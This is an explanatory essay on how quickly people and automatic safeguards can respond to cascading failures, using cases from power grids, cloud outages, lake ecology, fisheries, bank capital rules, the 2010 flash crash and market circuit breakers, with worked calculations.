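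Under the nuclear rule, a planner for the Spanish grid on the morning of 28 April would have had to assume no help from the disconnected shunt reactors in the first half hour of any voltage rise. Someone had to switch them on. The grid would therefore have needed enough automatic control, or enough reactors already in service, to survive without them. That would have cost money on every ordinary day, which is the main argument against applying the rule everywhere.

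### Fifty minutes to a diagnosis

Cloud engineers can change software from their desks, so the action itself may take seconds. Finding out what to change can take far longer. In Amazon's outage of October 2025, the database DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time because a fault in an automated system had left its internet address blank. The company's own account gives the times:

| Stage | Time | Minutes since the start |
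|---|---|---|
| Engineers identify the address records as the source | 12:38 a.m. | 50 |
| Temporary measures reconnect some internal services | 1:15 a.m. | 87 |
| Engineers restore all the address records | 2:25 a.m. | 157 |
| Customers can connect again | 2:40 a.m. | 172 |

The last 15 minutes were the effect part of the latency, the time it took for the faulty address information stored on customers' computers to expire.

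The virtual-server service EC2 took longer to recover because a system that manages its physical machines was overloaded. So much work was waiting that tasks timed out before they could finish, then rejoined the queue, much like retries in a metastable failure. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this, and they tried several measures before they began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system at 4:14 a.m., 109 minutes after the address records were back. The remedy then took 74 minutes to clear the problem. A rehearsed procedure could have saved much of the 109 minutes, but it would not have made the remedy work faster.

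## Can institutions act in time?

Amazon's engineers ended their outage in hours. A fisheries agency may need years to lower a catch limit, and regulators usually give banks up to a year's notice before requiring them to hold more capital. Institutions this slow depend on fragility warnings, and whether a warning comes early enough depends on which part of the response is slow. It may be the decision, as when a committee argues for ten years about a fishing ban that anglers could obey the next day. It may also be the time an action takes to work, as when a committee agrees at once to replant a shoreline but the trees take decades to grow.

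### Anglers and fallen trees

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock's (2009) fishery model contains both kinds of remedy. It represents the sport fishery in the lakes of northern Wisconsin, where adult bass protect young bass by keeping smaller fish scarce, much the same feedback as in Carpenter's lake experiment. Anglers weaken this feedback by removing adult bass, as do people who build houses on the shore and clear trees that would otherwise fall into the water. In EPOnline's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009), Carpenter compares a sunken tree to a room with a refrigerator, because fish can hide and feed there. If either pressure goes too far, the fishery changes abruptly and stays changed.

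Managers in the model could cut angling in time even after the shift had begun, because adult bass decline gradually once the threshold is crossed. If anglers stop while enough adults are left, the population can grow back. Restoring the shoreline at that stage is too late, because the bass keep declining while the new trees grow. Carpenter told EPOnline that after a collapse caused by habitat loss, "you have to start over".

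He also said that the indicators gave a signal before the breakdown in both cases. This is compatible with their large increases coming only during the shift, because the early part of the rise is small. Near a tipping point at which a stable state disappears, the recovery rate typically falls with the square root of the remaining distance, and the variance rises in inverse proportion. Suppose that building on the shore brings a lake to such a point at a steady pace over 40 years:

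| Time left before the tipping point | Variance, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 1 |
| 10 years | 2 times |
| 2.5 years | 4 times |
| 5 months | 10 times |

The variance takes 30 years to double, and slow recovery would make the measurements lag further behind. An agency that can close a fishery within a month could wait for the fourfold rise, but one that has to grow trees would need to act while the rise was still too small to distinguish from the effect of a few stormy summers.

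Biggs and her co-authors therefore want researchers to define critical levels of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of looking for changes in it. They proposed an indicator for this purpose that compares slow fluctuations with fast ones. Better statistics would not be enough, however. Biggs told the Stockholm Resilience Centre that there is often a "discrete window for policy action", and the centre advises against waiting for visible damage before acting.

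### Seventy years' notice

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, worked out how long such a window might be for a lake that phosphorus turns from clear to murky. Their model, adapted from one by Carpenter and Brock, includes a feedback in which phosphorus that has settled on the lake bed returns to the water. Phosphorus enters the lake either straight from an industrial pipe or from farmland, where it builds up in the soil and leaches out slowly.

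A factory can stop its discharge at once by shutting a pipe. Farmers can stop spreading fertiliser just as quickly, but the soil goes on releasing the phosphorus it already holds. If a share c of that phosphorus leaches out each year, the store takes 0.693/c years to halve, which is 69 years at 1 per cent a year.

The researchers let the simulated lake tip, then went back a number of years, applied a response and ran the model again. Their fast response began at once and removed all phosphorus inputs within two years. In the slow one, managers did nothing for ten years, then took another 50 to halve the inputs. The researchers also tested how far ahead six indicators could detect the shift.

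| Source of phosphorus | Warning needed for the fast response | Warning needed for the slow response | Reliable warning from the best indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial pipe | 30 years at most | 30 years | up to 40 years |
| Farmland | at least 35 years | at least 70 years | up to 5 years |

Even a slow bureaucracy would have had enough warning for the pipe, but the best available warning for the farmland was 30 years too short for the fastest response. The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 20 years for a fast response, without specifying which source it means, but that is still four times the warning the indicators gave for farmland.

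A more sensitive indicator would have had little to detect. With phosphorus from farmland, the return from the lake bed had reached only 1 per cent of its maximum rate 22 years before the shift, and an observer who noticed it then would have been 13 years too late for the fast response. Sixty years before the shift, it was at 0.1 per cent, and random variation from the weather can easily hide a change that small.

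Contamin and Ellison counted an indicator as reliable if its error score was below 30. A warning that came too late added five times as much to the score as one that came too early. An indicator would score 30 if it was late in 6 per cent of runs and never early, or early in 30 per cent and never late. The weight of five was arbitrary, but they report that other weights would not change their overall findings.

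Even when managers in the model responded too late to stop it from tipping, the lake became clear again sooner if they had started earlier.

### The bloom that stopped

Both models assume that people who act on an indicator can reverse a change in a real ecosystem. Pace and co-authors (2017) tested this on a whole lake in *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*. Cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae, can multiply into a thick bloom when a lake receives too many nutrients. The researchers gradually added nutrients to an experimental lake, much as farms or a city upstream might, according to the University of Virginia. They set limits in advance for variance, autocorrelation and similar indicators, then monitored them.

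Two other lakes served as comparisons. One received no added nutrients, which showed the effect of the season's weather alone. The other received nutrients throughout, which showed what might happen if nobody responded to a warning.

When the indicators in the experimental lake crossed their limits, the team stopped adding nutrients. Algal pigments, oxygen saturation and pH soon fell to levels like those in the lake without added nutrients. A large bloom formed in the lake that kept receiving nutrients.

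This is better evidence than a simulation, and it fills a gap left by Carpenter's earlier experiment with bass, in which nobody tried to reverse the shift. But the team treated only one lake. The continuously enriched lake was a different lake on a different schedule, so its bloom cannot prove that the experimental lake would have had one of the same size. How early the warning came is also debatable. Carpenter, a co-author, said in WisContext's *Study Shows Possible Way To Head Off Algal Blooms* (2016) that stopping the nutrients had prevented the bloom, whereas the paper's title calls the result a reversal. The algae had evidently begun to multiply, so the signal was partly detecting the start of a bloom rather than predicting one.

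Above all, the researchers controlled the supply of nutrients themselves. They had agreed on the limits beforehand, so the decision took almost no time, and they only had to stop adding nutrients to carry it out. Carpenter put the warning time at two to about six weeks, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts. That may be enough time for the manager of a drinking-water reservoir to switch to another supply. WisContext notes that the method may not stop blooms in large lakes with many sources of nutrients, such as manure from numerous farms.

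The warning time also varies. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six whole-lake nutrient additions, five of which led to blooms. In all but one case, at least one indicator signalled before the peak, and larger blooms came with more signals. The warnings came 1 to 61 days before the blooms. A water company that needs a day to change its supply might be able to act on nearly all of them, but many would come too late for a council that needs a month to restrict fertiliser.

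### When the decision is the slow part

In the fishery model, angling counts as quick to change because people can stop fishing at any time. In practice, officials first have to tell them to stop. Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012), in *How long can fisheries management delay action*, collected cases in which fisheries managers were slow to adopt the catch limits that scientists recommended:

| Fishery | Delay | Reason |
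|---|---|---|
| Lake IJsselmeer, Netherlands | 15 to 25 years, and continuing in 2008 | to spare fishers short-term losses |
| Minke whales, North Pacific | 12 years | scientific uncertainty prolonged the calculation of limits |
| Orange roughy, south-eastern Australia | 5 to 7 years | a debate about the species' biology |
| Australian Commonwealth fisheries | 3 to 5 years | the schedule for strategic assessments |
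| Sharks and rays, North Sea | 2 years | scientists assessed the stocks every second year |

Several stocks of orange roughy had collapsed by the time the recommended limits came into force. These fisheries are examples, so they can't be used to estimate a typical delay. A better indicator would help in only some of them. More frequent assessments would shorten the delay for North Sea sharks. On Lake IJsselmeer, managers were reluctant to impose losses on fishers, so an earlier warning might just have given the managers more time to put off the decision.

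Brown and colleagues simulated fish stocks whose growth rate fell by half over 50 years. In the simulation, managers cut the catch only after scientists had recommended it for a set number of years, but raised it as soon as the advice allowed. Managers of Canada's Atlantic groundfish once followed a similarly lopsided rule, making only half of each recommended cut but granting every recommended increase in full.

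Delays of more than five years made collapse more likely. With a 15-year delay, the total catch over the half century was about 40 per cent lower on average than with no delay, so the fishers it was meant to protect caught fewer fish. Fast-growing stocks were more likely to collapse than slow-growing ones because managers responded to good years by allowing large catches, then failed to reduce them.

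If managers cannot decide faster, they can leave a wider safety margin. The researchers calculated how much catch a fishery would have to give up to keep the risk of collapse at 5 per cent despite the delay. For delays under five years, it was less than 5 per cent of the catch. For longer delays, it was about 15 per cent while growth was declining, or about 10 per cent if scientists kept their estimate of the growth rate up to date. Lowering the maximum catch worked better than adjusting the stock levels that trigger a cut, because trigger levels are little use when scientists misjudge how many fish there are.

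### A year's notice for banks

In banking, the rules themselves create part of the delay. A long credit boom makes a banking system fragile, because many borrowers may then default at the same time if incomes or house prices fall. Economists often measure such booms by the credit-to-GDP gap. They divide the debts of households and non-financial companies by the country's annual output (GDP), then subtract the ratio's long-run trend. If debts are 150 per cent of GDP and the trend is 144 per cent, the gap is 6 percentage points.

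Regulators can respond with a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in a boom and may use in a slump. Losses then reduce the buffer before they threaten a bank's solvency or force it to cut lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published a guide for the buffer in 2010. Under the guide, the buffer starts at a gap of 2 points and rises steadily with the gap, reaching 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. At a gap of 6 points, a bank with $100 million of these assets would need an extra $1.25 million in capital.

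Banks normally get up to 12 months to comply with an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer, so that they can retain profits or issue shares instead of refusing loans. Regulators can release the buffer immediately. Partly because increases take this long, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) requires a signal at least 18 months before a crisis for policymakers to be able to use it. Statistics also arrive late, and officials usually want to see a trend continue before they act. If the data take three months and the decision another three, the total delay is 18 months.

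Drehmann and Juselius also set an upper limit of five years on lead time. If policymakers act on a warning that comes much earlier, their measures impose costs for a long time without visible benefit, and people may stop supporting the policy before the crisis arrives. The two also want a signal that stays on once it has appeared, because officials who wait for confirmation will not act on one that turns on and off.

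The credit gap performed best at longer horizons among the indicators compared. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments performed better. A regulator who waits for this later signal may have better evidence but too little time to raise the buffer.

The gap can narrow while debts are still high, because the trend catches up with the data after a long boom. It may also widen for healthy reasons in a country where people are only beginning to use banks. The Basel Committee therefore treats the guide as a starting point for judgement.

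Britain has experienced this delay. In December 2019 the Bank of England announced that the buffer would rise from 1 to 2 per cent a year later. In March 2020, as the pandemic struck, it cut the buffer to zero with immediate effect. Banks could use the 1 per cent they already had, but the second 1 per cent had not yet taken effect. Nobody could have predicted the pandemic from credit statistics. Under the hazard formula, even if triggers arrive at a rate of only 5 per cent a year, there is a 7 per cent chance that one will arrive before an 18-month response is complete.

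### Eighteen false alarms out of twenty-five

Earlier warnings are usually less certain, so people who act on them will often be responding to false alarms. The flood economists' rule determines how many false alarms they should tolerate. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm, P, exceeds the cost of acting, C, divided by the loss that acting avoids, La.

Take an invented country and 100 periods of three years each, ten of which end in a banking crisis. A wide credit gap appears before seven of the crises, and also in 18 of the 90 quiet periods. Of its 25 warnings, then, 18 are false, and the probability of a crisis after a warning is 7/25, or 28 per cent. A second signal, based on borrowers' repayments, appears later. It precedes five crises and also appears in five quiet periods, which makes the probability 50 per cent. The regulator can choose between three measures:

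| Measure | Cost each time | Loss avoided if a crisis comes | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection of banks | $20 million | $1 billion | 2 per cent |
| Capital buffer | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20 per cent |
| Strict cap on lending | $4 billion | $10 billion | 40 per cent |

Raising the buffer after each of the 25 credit-gap warnings costs $25 billion and avoids losses of $35 billion, a net gain of $10 billion even though most of the warnings were false. Capping lending after the same warnings is not justified, because it would cost $100 billion and avoid losses of only $70 billion. With the second signal, the cap would cost $40 billion and avoid losses of $50 billion, but it would not avoid those losses if the signal came six months before a crisis and the cap needed a year to work.

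The regulator should inspect the banks closely all the time, without waiting for a warning. Even in the 75 periods without a wide credit gap, three crises occur, a probability of 4 per cent, which is above the 2 per cent threshold.

The same rule explains the weights in the phosphorus study. A false alarm costs C, while a miss costs La − C, the avoidable loss minus the money saved by not acting. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, La is six times C, so a lake manager who uses those weights should act on any probability above one in six.

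Ecologists have drawn similar conclusions about measures that need no warning. Selkoe (2015) argues that preserving an ecosystem's resilience early is likely to be cheaper and more effective than halting or reversing a tipping point late, and recommends spending more on monitoring and mitigation as the danger grows. In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Pace says it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start than to rely on his team's warnings. Britain's 2 per cent buffer follows the same reasoning. The Bank of England intended it as the level for ordinary times, so that banks would already have the capital when a shock came. But people have to pay for such measures every year, including farmers and borrowers who may never see the harm prevented.

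A measure that people can undo is cheaper to try. Suppose that the buffer's cost of $1 billion is spread evenly over three years, and that the regulator can recognise a false alarm after one year and withdraw it. A false alarm then costs only a third of a billion, written F. Acting is worthwhile if the expected gain, P × (La − C), is larger than the expected waste, (1 − P) × F. That gives

P > F / (F + La − C).

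The threshold falls from 20 per cent to just under 8, so the regulator can act on much weaker evidence, which is usually available sooner. A reservoir manager who switches supply for a fortnight can do the same. Replanting a shoreline doesn't have this advantage, because most of the expense comes at the beginning.

The calculation assumes that the regulator can recognise a false alarm, which is difficult. One quiet year is weak evidence of a false alarm, because a correct warning may come as much as five years before the crisis. A regulator who withdraws the buffer because nothing has happened could remove it just before the banks need it. A sustained fall in debt would be a better reason to withdraw it, although a narrower credit gap might only mean that the trend has caught up with debt.

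## Which responses have to be automatic, and when do they do harm?

A regulator who raises a capital buffer has months to reconsider, but a device that acts within a second leaves no time for that and can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. People therefore have good reason not to automate a decision when they have time to make it themselves.

A person can start a response if people can reliably complete it before the point of no return, even under difficult conditions. Otherwise, the response has to start automatically. If machines can't act in time either, or if every automatic action might make matters worse, people have to make the system less fragile before a trigger occurs.

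A reservoir manager with two weeks' warning of an algal bloom can switch supplies by hand. Spain's grid needed automatic voltage control because operators could not switch reactors quickly enough. Even filters that acted almost instantly left too many routes open to the faster simulated computer worm, so the remedy was to patch the computers in advance.

Some automatic devices only buy time for people. If a pause of length p freezes a cascade completely, people can still prevent the harm as long as

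lead time + p > L.

A 15-minute pause gives an operator whose latency L is five minutes ample time to respond, but almost nothing except another computer program can respond within a five-second pause.

### Stopping a chain of sales

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. It protects one investor from a long decline, but the sale pushes the price down and may set off the next investor's order. Suppose that selling 100 contracts lowers a price by one point, and that stop-loss orders for 80 contracts are waiting at each point below the current price. An initial fall of 2 points sets off the sale of 160 contracts, which lowers the price by another 1.6 points, and so on. The total fall is

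2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points.

If stop-loss orders to sell 100 or more contracts were waiting at each point, each round of selling would be at least as large as the one before. The fall would continue until those orders ran out or new buyers appeared.

CME Group runs the Chicago exchange for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The exchange has a safeguard against such chains, called Stop Logic. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, explains how it worked at the time:

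- Input: the exchange's computer compares the latest price with the stop-loss orders that are waiting.
- Threshold: it intervenes if those orders could set one another off and move the price by more than 6 points, which was then a little over half a per cent.
- Action: trading in the contract stops for five seconds during the day, or ten seconds at other times. Traders can enter new orders during the pause.
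- Release: trading resumes when the time is up.

The exchange originally developed Stop Logic for quiet contracts at night, when a few orders could move the price a long way. It had also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, share prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. Then, shortly after 2:40 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the sequence from the full record of orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, and for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

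| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | a fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:42 | the steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | Stop Logic pauses the E-mini, which has lost almost 5 per cent in three and a half minutes |
| 2:45:33 | trading resumes, and the price rises almost at once |
| 2:49 | shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
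| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 2:55 | the E-mini has regained its level from before the crash |
| 3:00 | most individual share prices have largely recovered |

In their final report, published in September 2010, the regulators blamed both the large selling program and an already unsettled market. CME Group defended the seller. The program was designed to account for 9 per cent of trading volume, but it made less than 5 per cent of the sales during the steepest fall, and more than half of its selling came while the market was rising again. However, a program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells faster when other people's panic raises the volume, which is a feedback loop even if the program's own share stays small.

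US prosecutors later named another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, and accused him of placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Aldrich and his co-authors think he is an unlikely cause. They estimate that a typical batch of his orders would have moved the price by no more than about 0.02 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent), whereas the price fell by about 500 basis points before the pause.

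### Did five seconds save the market?

The timing suggests that the pause helped. According to CME Group, several traders sold 1,100 contracts just before the pause, and the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. When trading resumed, the gap was a quarter of a point again, and the price then rose by more than 40 points. The company credits the pause with the rally, though it has an interest in saying so. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' joint advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

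Aldrich and his co-authors are more doubtful. Before the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange responded to changes in the E-mini's price within 7 or 8 milliseconds. They found no such response in the eight minutes after the pause, and it returned at about 2:55. For about three minutes, SPY traded at a premium to the E-mini that reached at least five index points. Traders would usually have bought the E-mini and sold SPY until the gap closed. The researchers suspect that too few traders could still do this because many had reached their firms' limits on holdings.

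They also found a rival explanation for the recovery. Reports of SPY trades arrived increasingly late during the crash, so traders were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data system began to label the late reports, and prices immediately began to recover. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

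The pause probably interrupted a chain of sales in one contract, but it did not restore order in the share market. More than three minutes after the pause ended, Accenture's shares fell to one cent.

The two markets handled stop-loss orders differently, which may help to explain why some shares fell so far. On the futures exchange, a stop-loss order could sell at most 12 points below the price that triggered it, whereas many stop-loss orders in the share market could sell at any price. Some dealers had posted offers to buy at a cent only because a rule required them to always quote a price, and these were sometimes the only offers left. The regulators' preliminary report found that 86 per cent of securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, while the rest fell further.

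Slowing down one exchange may also have made matters worse elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too quickly, so that more buyers could arrive. But other exchanges kept trading the same shares, and some sellers sent their orders there instead. The regulators heard arguments both that this had deepened the fall and that it had softened it, and did not decide between them in their preliminary report.

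### Why the whole market never stopped

US exchanges also had market-wide circuit breakers, which they had adopted in 1988 after the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23 per cent in a single day. A fall of 250 points, about 12 per cent at the time, would halt trading for an hour.

The exchanges set these limits in points, so each limit became a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. By 27 October 1997 the first limit, 350 points, was only about 4.5 per cent of the index. Trading halted for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. When it resumed, prices fell quickly to the second limit of 550 points, and the exchanges closed half an hour early. Regulators and exchanges agreed afterwards that a fall of 7 per cent had not justified closing the market.

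In 1998 they therefore raised the limits to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. They also switched off the 10 per cent halt after 2:30 p.m., so that a late fall would not prevent a normal close. The flash crash began about ten minutes after that cut-off, when only a 20 per cent fall could have stopped trading. At its lowest, the market was down 9 to 10 per cent. The old limits would have halted trading, but they would also have halted it on many days when the market was working properly.

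### Twelve hundred halts in a day

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares and funds. On 24 August 2015 these pauses added to the market disruption. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the regulator's count of 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds like SPY, whose shares trade all day.

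A fund's price should follow the value of the shares it owns. That morning, however, other safeguards against a panic had kept nearly half of the shares that such funds owned from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and dealers who bought a fund could not protect themselves by selling its shares. The safeguards that delayed trading in the shares thus contributed to the drops in fund prices that set off the pauses.

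This explanation doesn't cover every case. A large fund that follows Nasdaq shares also swung violently in price, although all of those shares had opened on schedule. And 80 per cent of exchange-traded products did not halt. The pauses may have spared some investors from selling at absurd prices, but when a fund halted three times, the first two pauses had evidently not led to a stable price.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

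China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. According to the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2016), trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) recounts that on 4 January, the rule's first day, prices reached the first limit at about 1:13 p.m. When trading resumed, they plunged to the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and that evening the regulator suspended the rule.

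The regulator's spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said it had done more harm than good. Analysts quoted in *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout* thought the two limits were too low and too close together.

A rough calculation shows why the gap between the limits matters. Suppose the index is as likely to rise as to fall, and its movement over the rest of a session has a standard deviation of 2 per cent. After a halt at 5 per cent, the chance of reaching the 7 per cent limit is about 32 per cent. If anxious trading doubles the standard deviation, the chance rises to 62 per cent. With a gap of ten percentage points, like the one between the first two American limits, the same doubling would raise the chance only from almost nothing to about 1 per cent.

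The breaker itself can cause some of this anxiety. An investor who may need to sell before the end of the day has to do so before trading stops. As the price approaches the limit, more investors reason this way, and their sales push it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a model in which investors know the rule and plan for it. Near the limit, prices become much more volatile, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. The higher volatility makes a halt more likely. In an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), the breaker also tends to lower share prices. Tests on market data in the final version support the model's predictions.

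Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied the two days in January and concluded that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. But two days are a small sample, prices were already falling before either halt, and nobody can observe how far they would have fallen without the breaker.

Basing halts on the volatility of the price instead of its level might weaken the magnet effect, as it does in the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*. Abolishing circuit breakers would leave markets exposed to runs like those on banks, in which investors sell only because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe the circuit breaker as the standard tool against such runs, but add that it is poorly understood and that its best design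 is often unclear.

### Cutting off customers to save the grid

Operators cannot pause a power grid while they decide what to do, because generators have to match demand at every moment. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which in Europe is 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. If the frequency falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse. Under-frequency load shedding prevents this by disconnecting some customers before the frequency falls that far.

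The speed of the fall depends on the energy E stored in the spinning generators. This energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a shortage of power P initially lowers the frequency at a rate of

50 × P / (2E) hertz per second.

Suppose a grid has a demand of 10,000 megawatts (MW) and 50,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. If it suddenly loses 2,000 MW of generation, its frequency falls from 50 Hz at a rate of 1 Hz per second. Its power stations disconnect at 47.5 Hz, two and a half seconds later, which is too soon for any control room to respond to an alarm.

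Relays at local substations measure the frequency directly. In this grid they have three thresholds, at 49.0, 48.6 and 48.2 Hz. When the frequency crosses a threshold, the relays for that stage disconnect 800 MW of demand within 0.2 seconds:

| Time since the loss | Frequency | What happens | Power balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50.00 Hz | a power station fails | 2,000 MW short |
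| 1.2 seconds | 48.80 Hz | the first stage takes effect | 1,200 MW short |
| 1.7 seconds | 48.48 Hz | the second stage takes effect | 400 MW short |
| 3.3 seconds | 48.16 Hz | the third stage takes effect | 400 MW to spare |

The frequency then begins to rise. Each stage slows the fall, so the relays disconnect only as many stages as necessary, although the 800 MW steps make this adjustment coarse. The calculation ignores reserve power stations, which would help only a little in the first three seconds.

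Reconnecting the customers is slower, because operators do it in small groups as replacement power becomes available. If they reconnected everyone at once while the power station was still out of service, the grid would again be 2,000 MW short.

Load shedding can fail if customers have solar panels. Suppose rooftop panels were supplying half the demand of the disconnected districts. Each stage then removes 800 MW of demand but also 400 MW of supply. The grid is still 800 MW short after all three stages, and the frequency falls to 47.5 Hz after 3.7 seconds. The relays have all worked as designed, but they have delayed the collapse by only 1.2 seconds.

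An automatic response can also act on the wrong problem. In Spain and Portugal, disconnecting customers raised a voltage that was already too high.

### Five seconds to an alert

Exchanges can stop a market, but a trading firm is usually better placed to stop its own faulty program. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use.

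The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* also covers the staff who have to use this function. The firm's monitoring system must alert them within five seconds of a relevant event, such as unexpected trading by an algorithm or orders that set off an exchange's circuit breaker. Staff with enough authority must be able to reach one another in an emergency. The firm must have a process for responding to an alert as soon as possible, which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, last updated the chapter in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) on 23 October 2025.

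The five-second limit covers detection, the rule about reaching colleagues shortens the decision, and the kill function makes the action almost instantaneous. But Article 12 requires only that the firm can cancel its orders, not that the cancellation starts automatically. If a person has to start it, the decision is likely to take up most of the total response latency.

Suppose that a faulty program buys $2 million of shares a second. If an alert comes after five seconds, the program has already spent $10 million. If the staff need another two minutes to work out what is happening and stop it, it will have spent $250 million. An automatic limit of $20 million would stop it after ten seconds. In an event like the half-second fall before the Chicago pause, an alert after five seconds would come when the fall was already over.

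Checks on each order can act earlier still. In 2010 the Chicago exchange automatically rejected any E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts, worth about $110 million, and any order priced more than 12 points from the last trade. Such a check needs no alert because the faulty order never enters the market. However, it cannot stop a thousand orders that each look reasonable and are harmful only in combination.

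The kill function cancels waiting orders but cannot undo completed trades, so the firm in the example would still own the shares it had bought by mistake. Cancelling every waiting order may also remove orders the firm placed to reduce its risk. To cancel only the faulty program's orders, staff need to know which program sent each one.

A withdrawal that protects one firm can hurt the market if many firms withdraw together. On 6 May 2010 some active traders partly withdrew at about 2:45 p.m., just as the E-mini most needed buyers. A kill function, which a European rule later required, would have had the same effect on the supply of orders.

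### Where to set the threshold

A sensitive threshold triggers a response earlier but also causes false trips. In the invented grid, moving the first stage of load shedding from 49.0 to 49.6 Hz would make it act 0.6 seconds earlier in the large failure. But suppose a small 200 MW power station fails and reserves replace its output evenly over ten seconds. The frequency would fall to 49.5 Hz and stop there without load shedding. With the threshold at 49.6 Hz, relays would disconnect 800 MW of customers in response to a loss of 200 MW, and the frequency would then rise too far.

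The trade-off between speed and false trips is often lopsided. For example, a device might take one reading a second, with readings that normally vary at random around zero in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A cascade starts at size 1 and doubles every ten seconds.

| Threshold | Time until the device trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 seconds | about 1,000 a year |
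| 5 | 23 seconds | about 9 a year |
| 6 | 26 seconds | one in 32 years |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 delays the trip by about six seconds, and the cascade is 50% larger when the device trips. But the higher threshold almost eliminates false trips, because large random fluctuations are extremely rare under a bell curve, while an exponentially growing cascade soon passes any fixed threshold. Real disturbances, especially in markets, produce extreme values far more often than a bell curve does, so an engineer should count false trips in past records rather than rely on the formula.

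Using several sensors can reduce both false trips and missed cascades. Suppose a sensor has a 1 per cent chance of a false trip in a year and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real cascade. If three such sensors fail independently, and the device acts when at least two of them detect a cascade, the chance of a false trip drops to about 0.03 per cent and the chance of a miss to 0.7 per cent. If the device acted on any single sensor, it would almost never miss a cascade, but the chance of a false trip would rise to 3 per cent. The improvement disappears if all three sensors share the same fault.

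Even devices with accurate sensors can together cause a cascade if each one's action pushes the others towards their thresholds. Each stop-loss sale makes the next more likely, as did each power plant disconnection in Spain. Load-shedding relays normally have the opposite effect, because each stage slows the fall in frequency and so makes the next stage less likely to trip.

Suppose 100 funds each sell automatically when a price has fallen by 5 per cent, and each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.2 percentage points. At that point they all sell, and the fall grows to 25 per cent. If the funds instead set their limits 0.4 points apart, starting at 5 per cent, the first sale takes the fall to 5.2 per cent. The next fund's limit is 5.4 per cent, so no other fund sells.

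The gap between limits has to be wider than the price fall caused by one sale, and the last fund would have to wait for a fall of almost 45 per cent before selling. No fund would volunteer to be last, and a fund that chooses its limit alone cannot see the limits the others have set.

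## How can people decide in advance what machines do in the moment?

A regulator with authority over all 100 funds could space out their selling limits, but only before the price begins to fall. After that, the computers act on whatever limits people have set. This suggests dividing the work between two loops. In the slow loop, people read fragility warnings and change the limits over hours, days or months. In the fast loop, machines compare each new measurement with the current limits and act as soon as one is crossed.

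The fast loop has to respond much faster than the cascade grows, so its latency should be well below 1/g, which was 12 seconds for the Slammer worm. The slow loop only has to be quick compared with the time between triggers, so a committee can have months to change a limit if the hazard rate is low.

### Banks that run or stay

Central bankers have usually had time to meet during a financial crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that AI may take that time away. They expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks.

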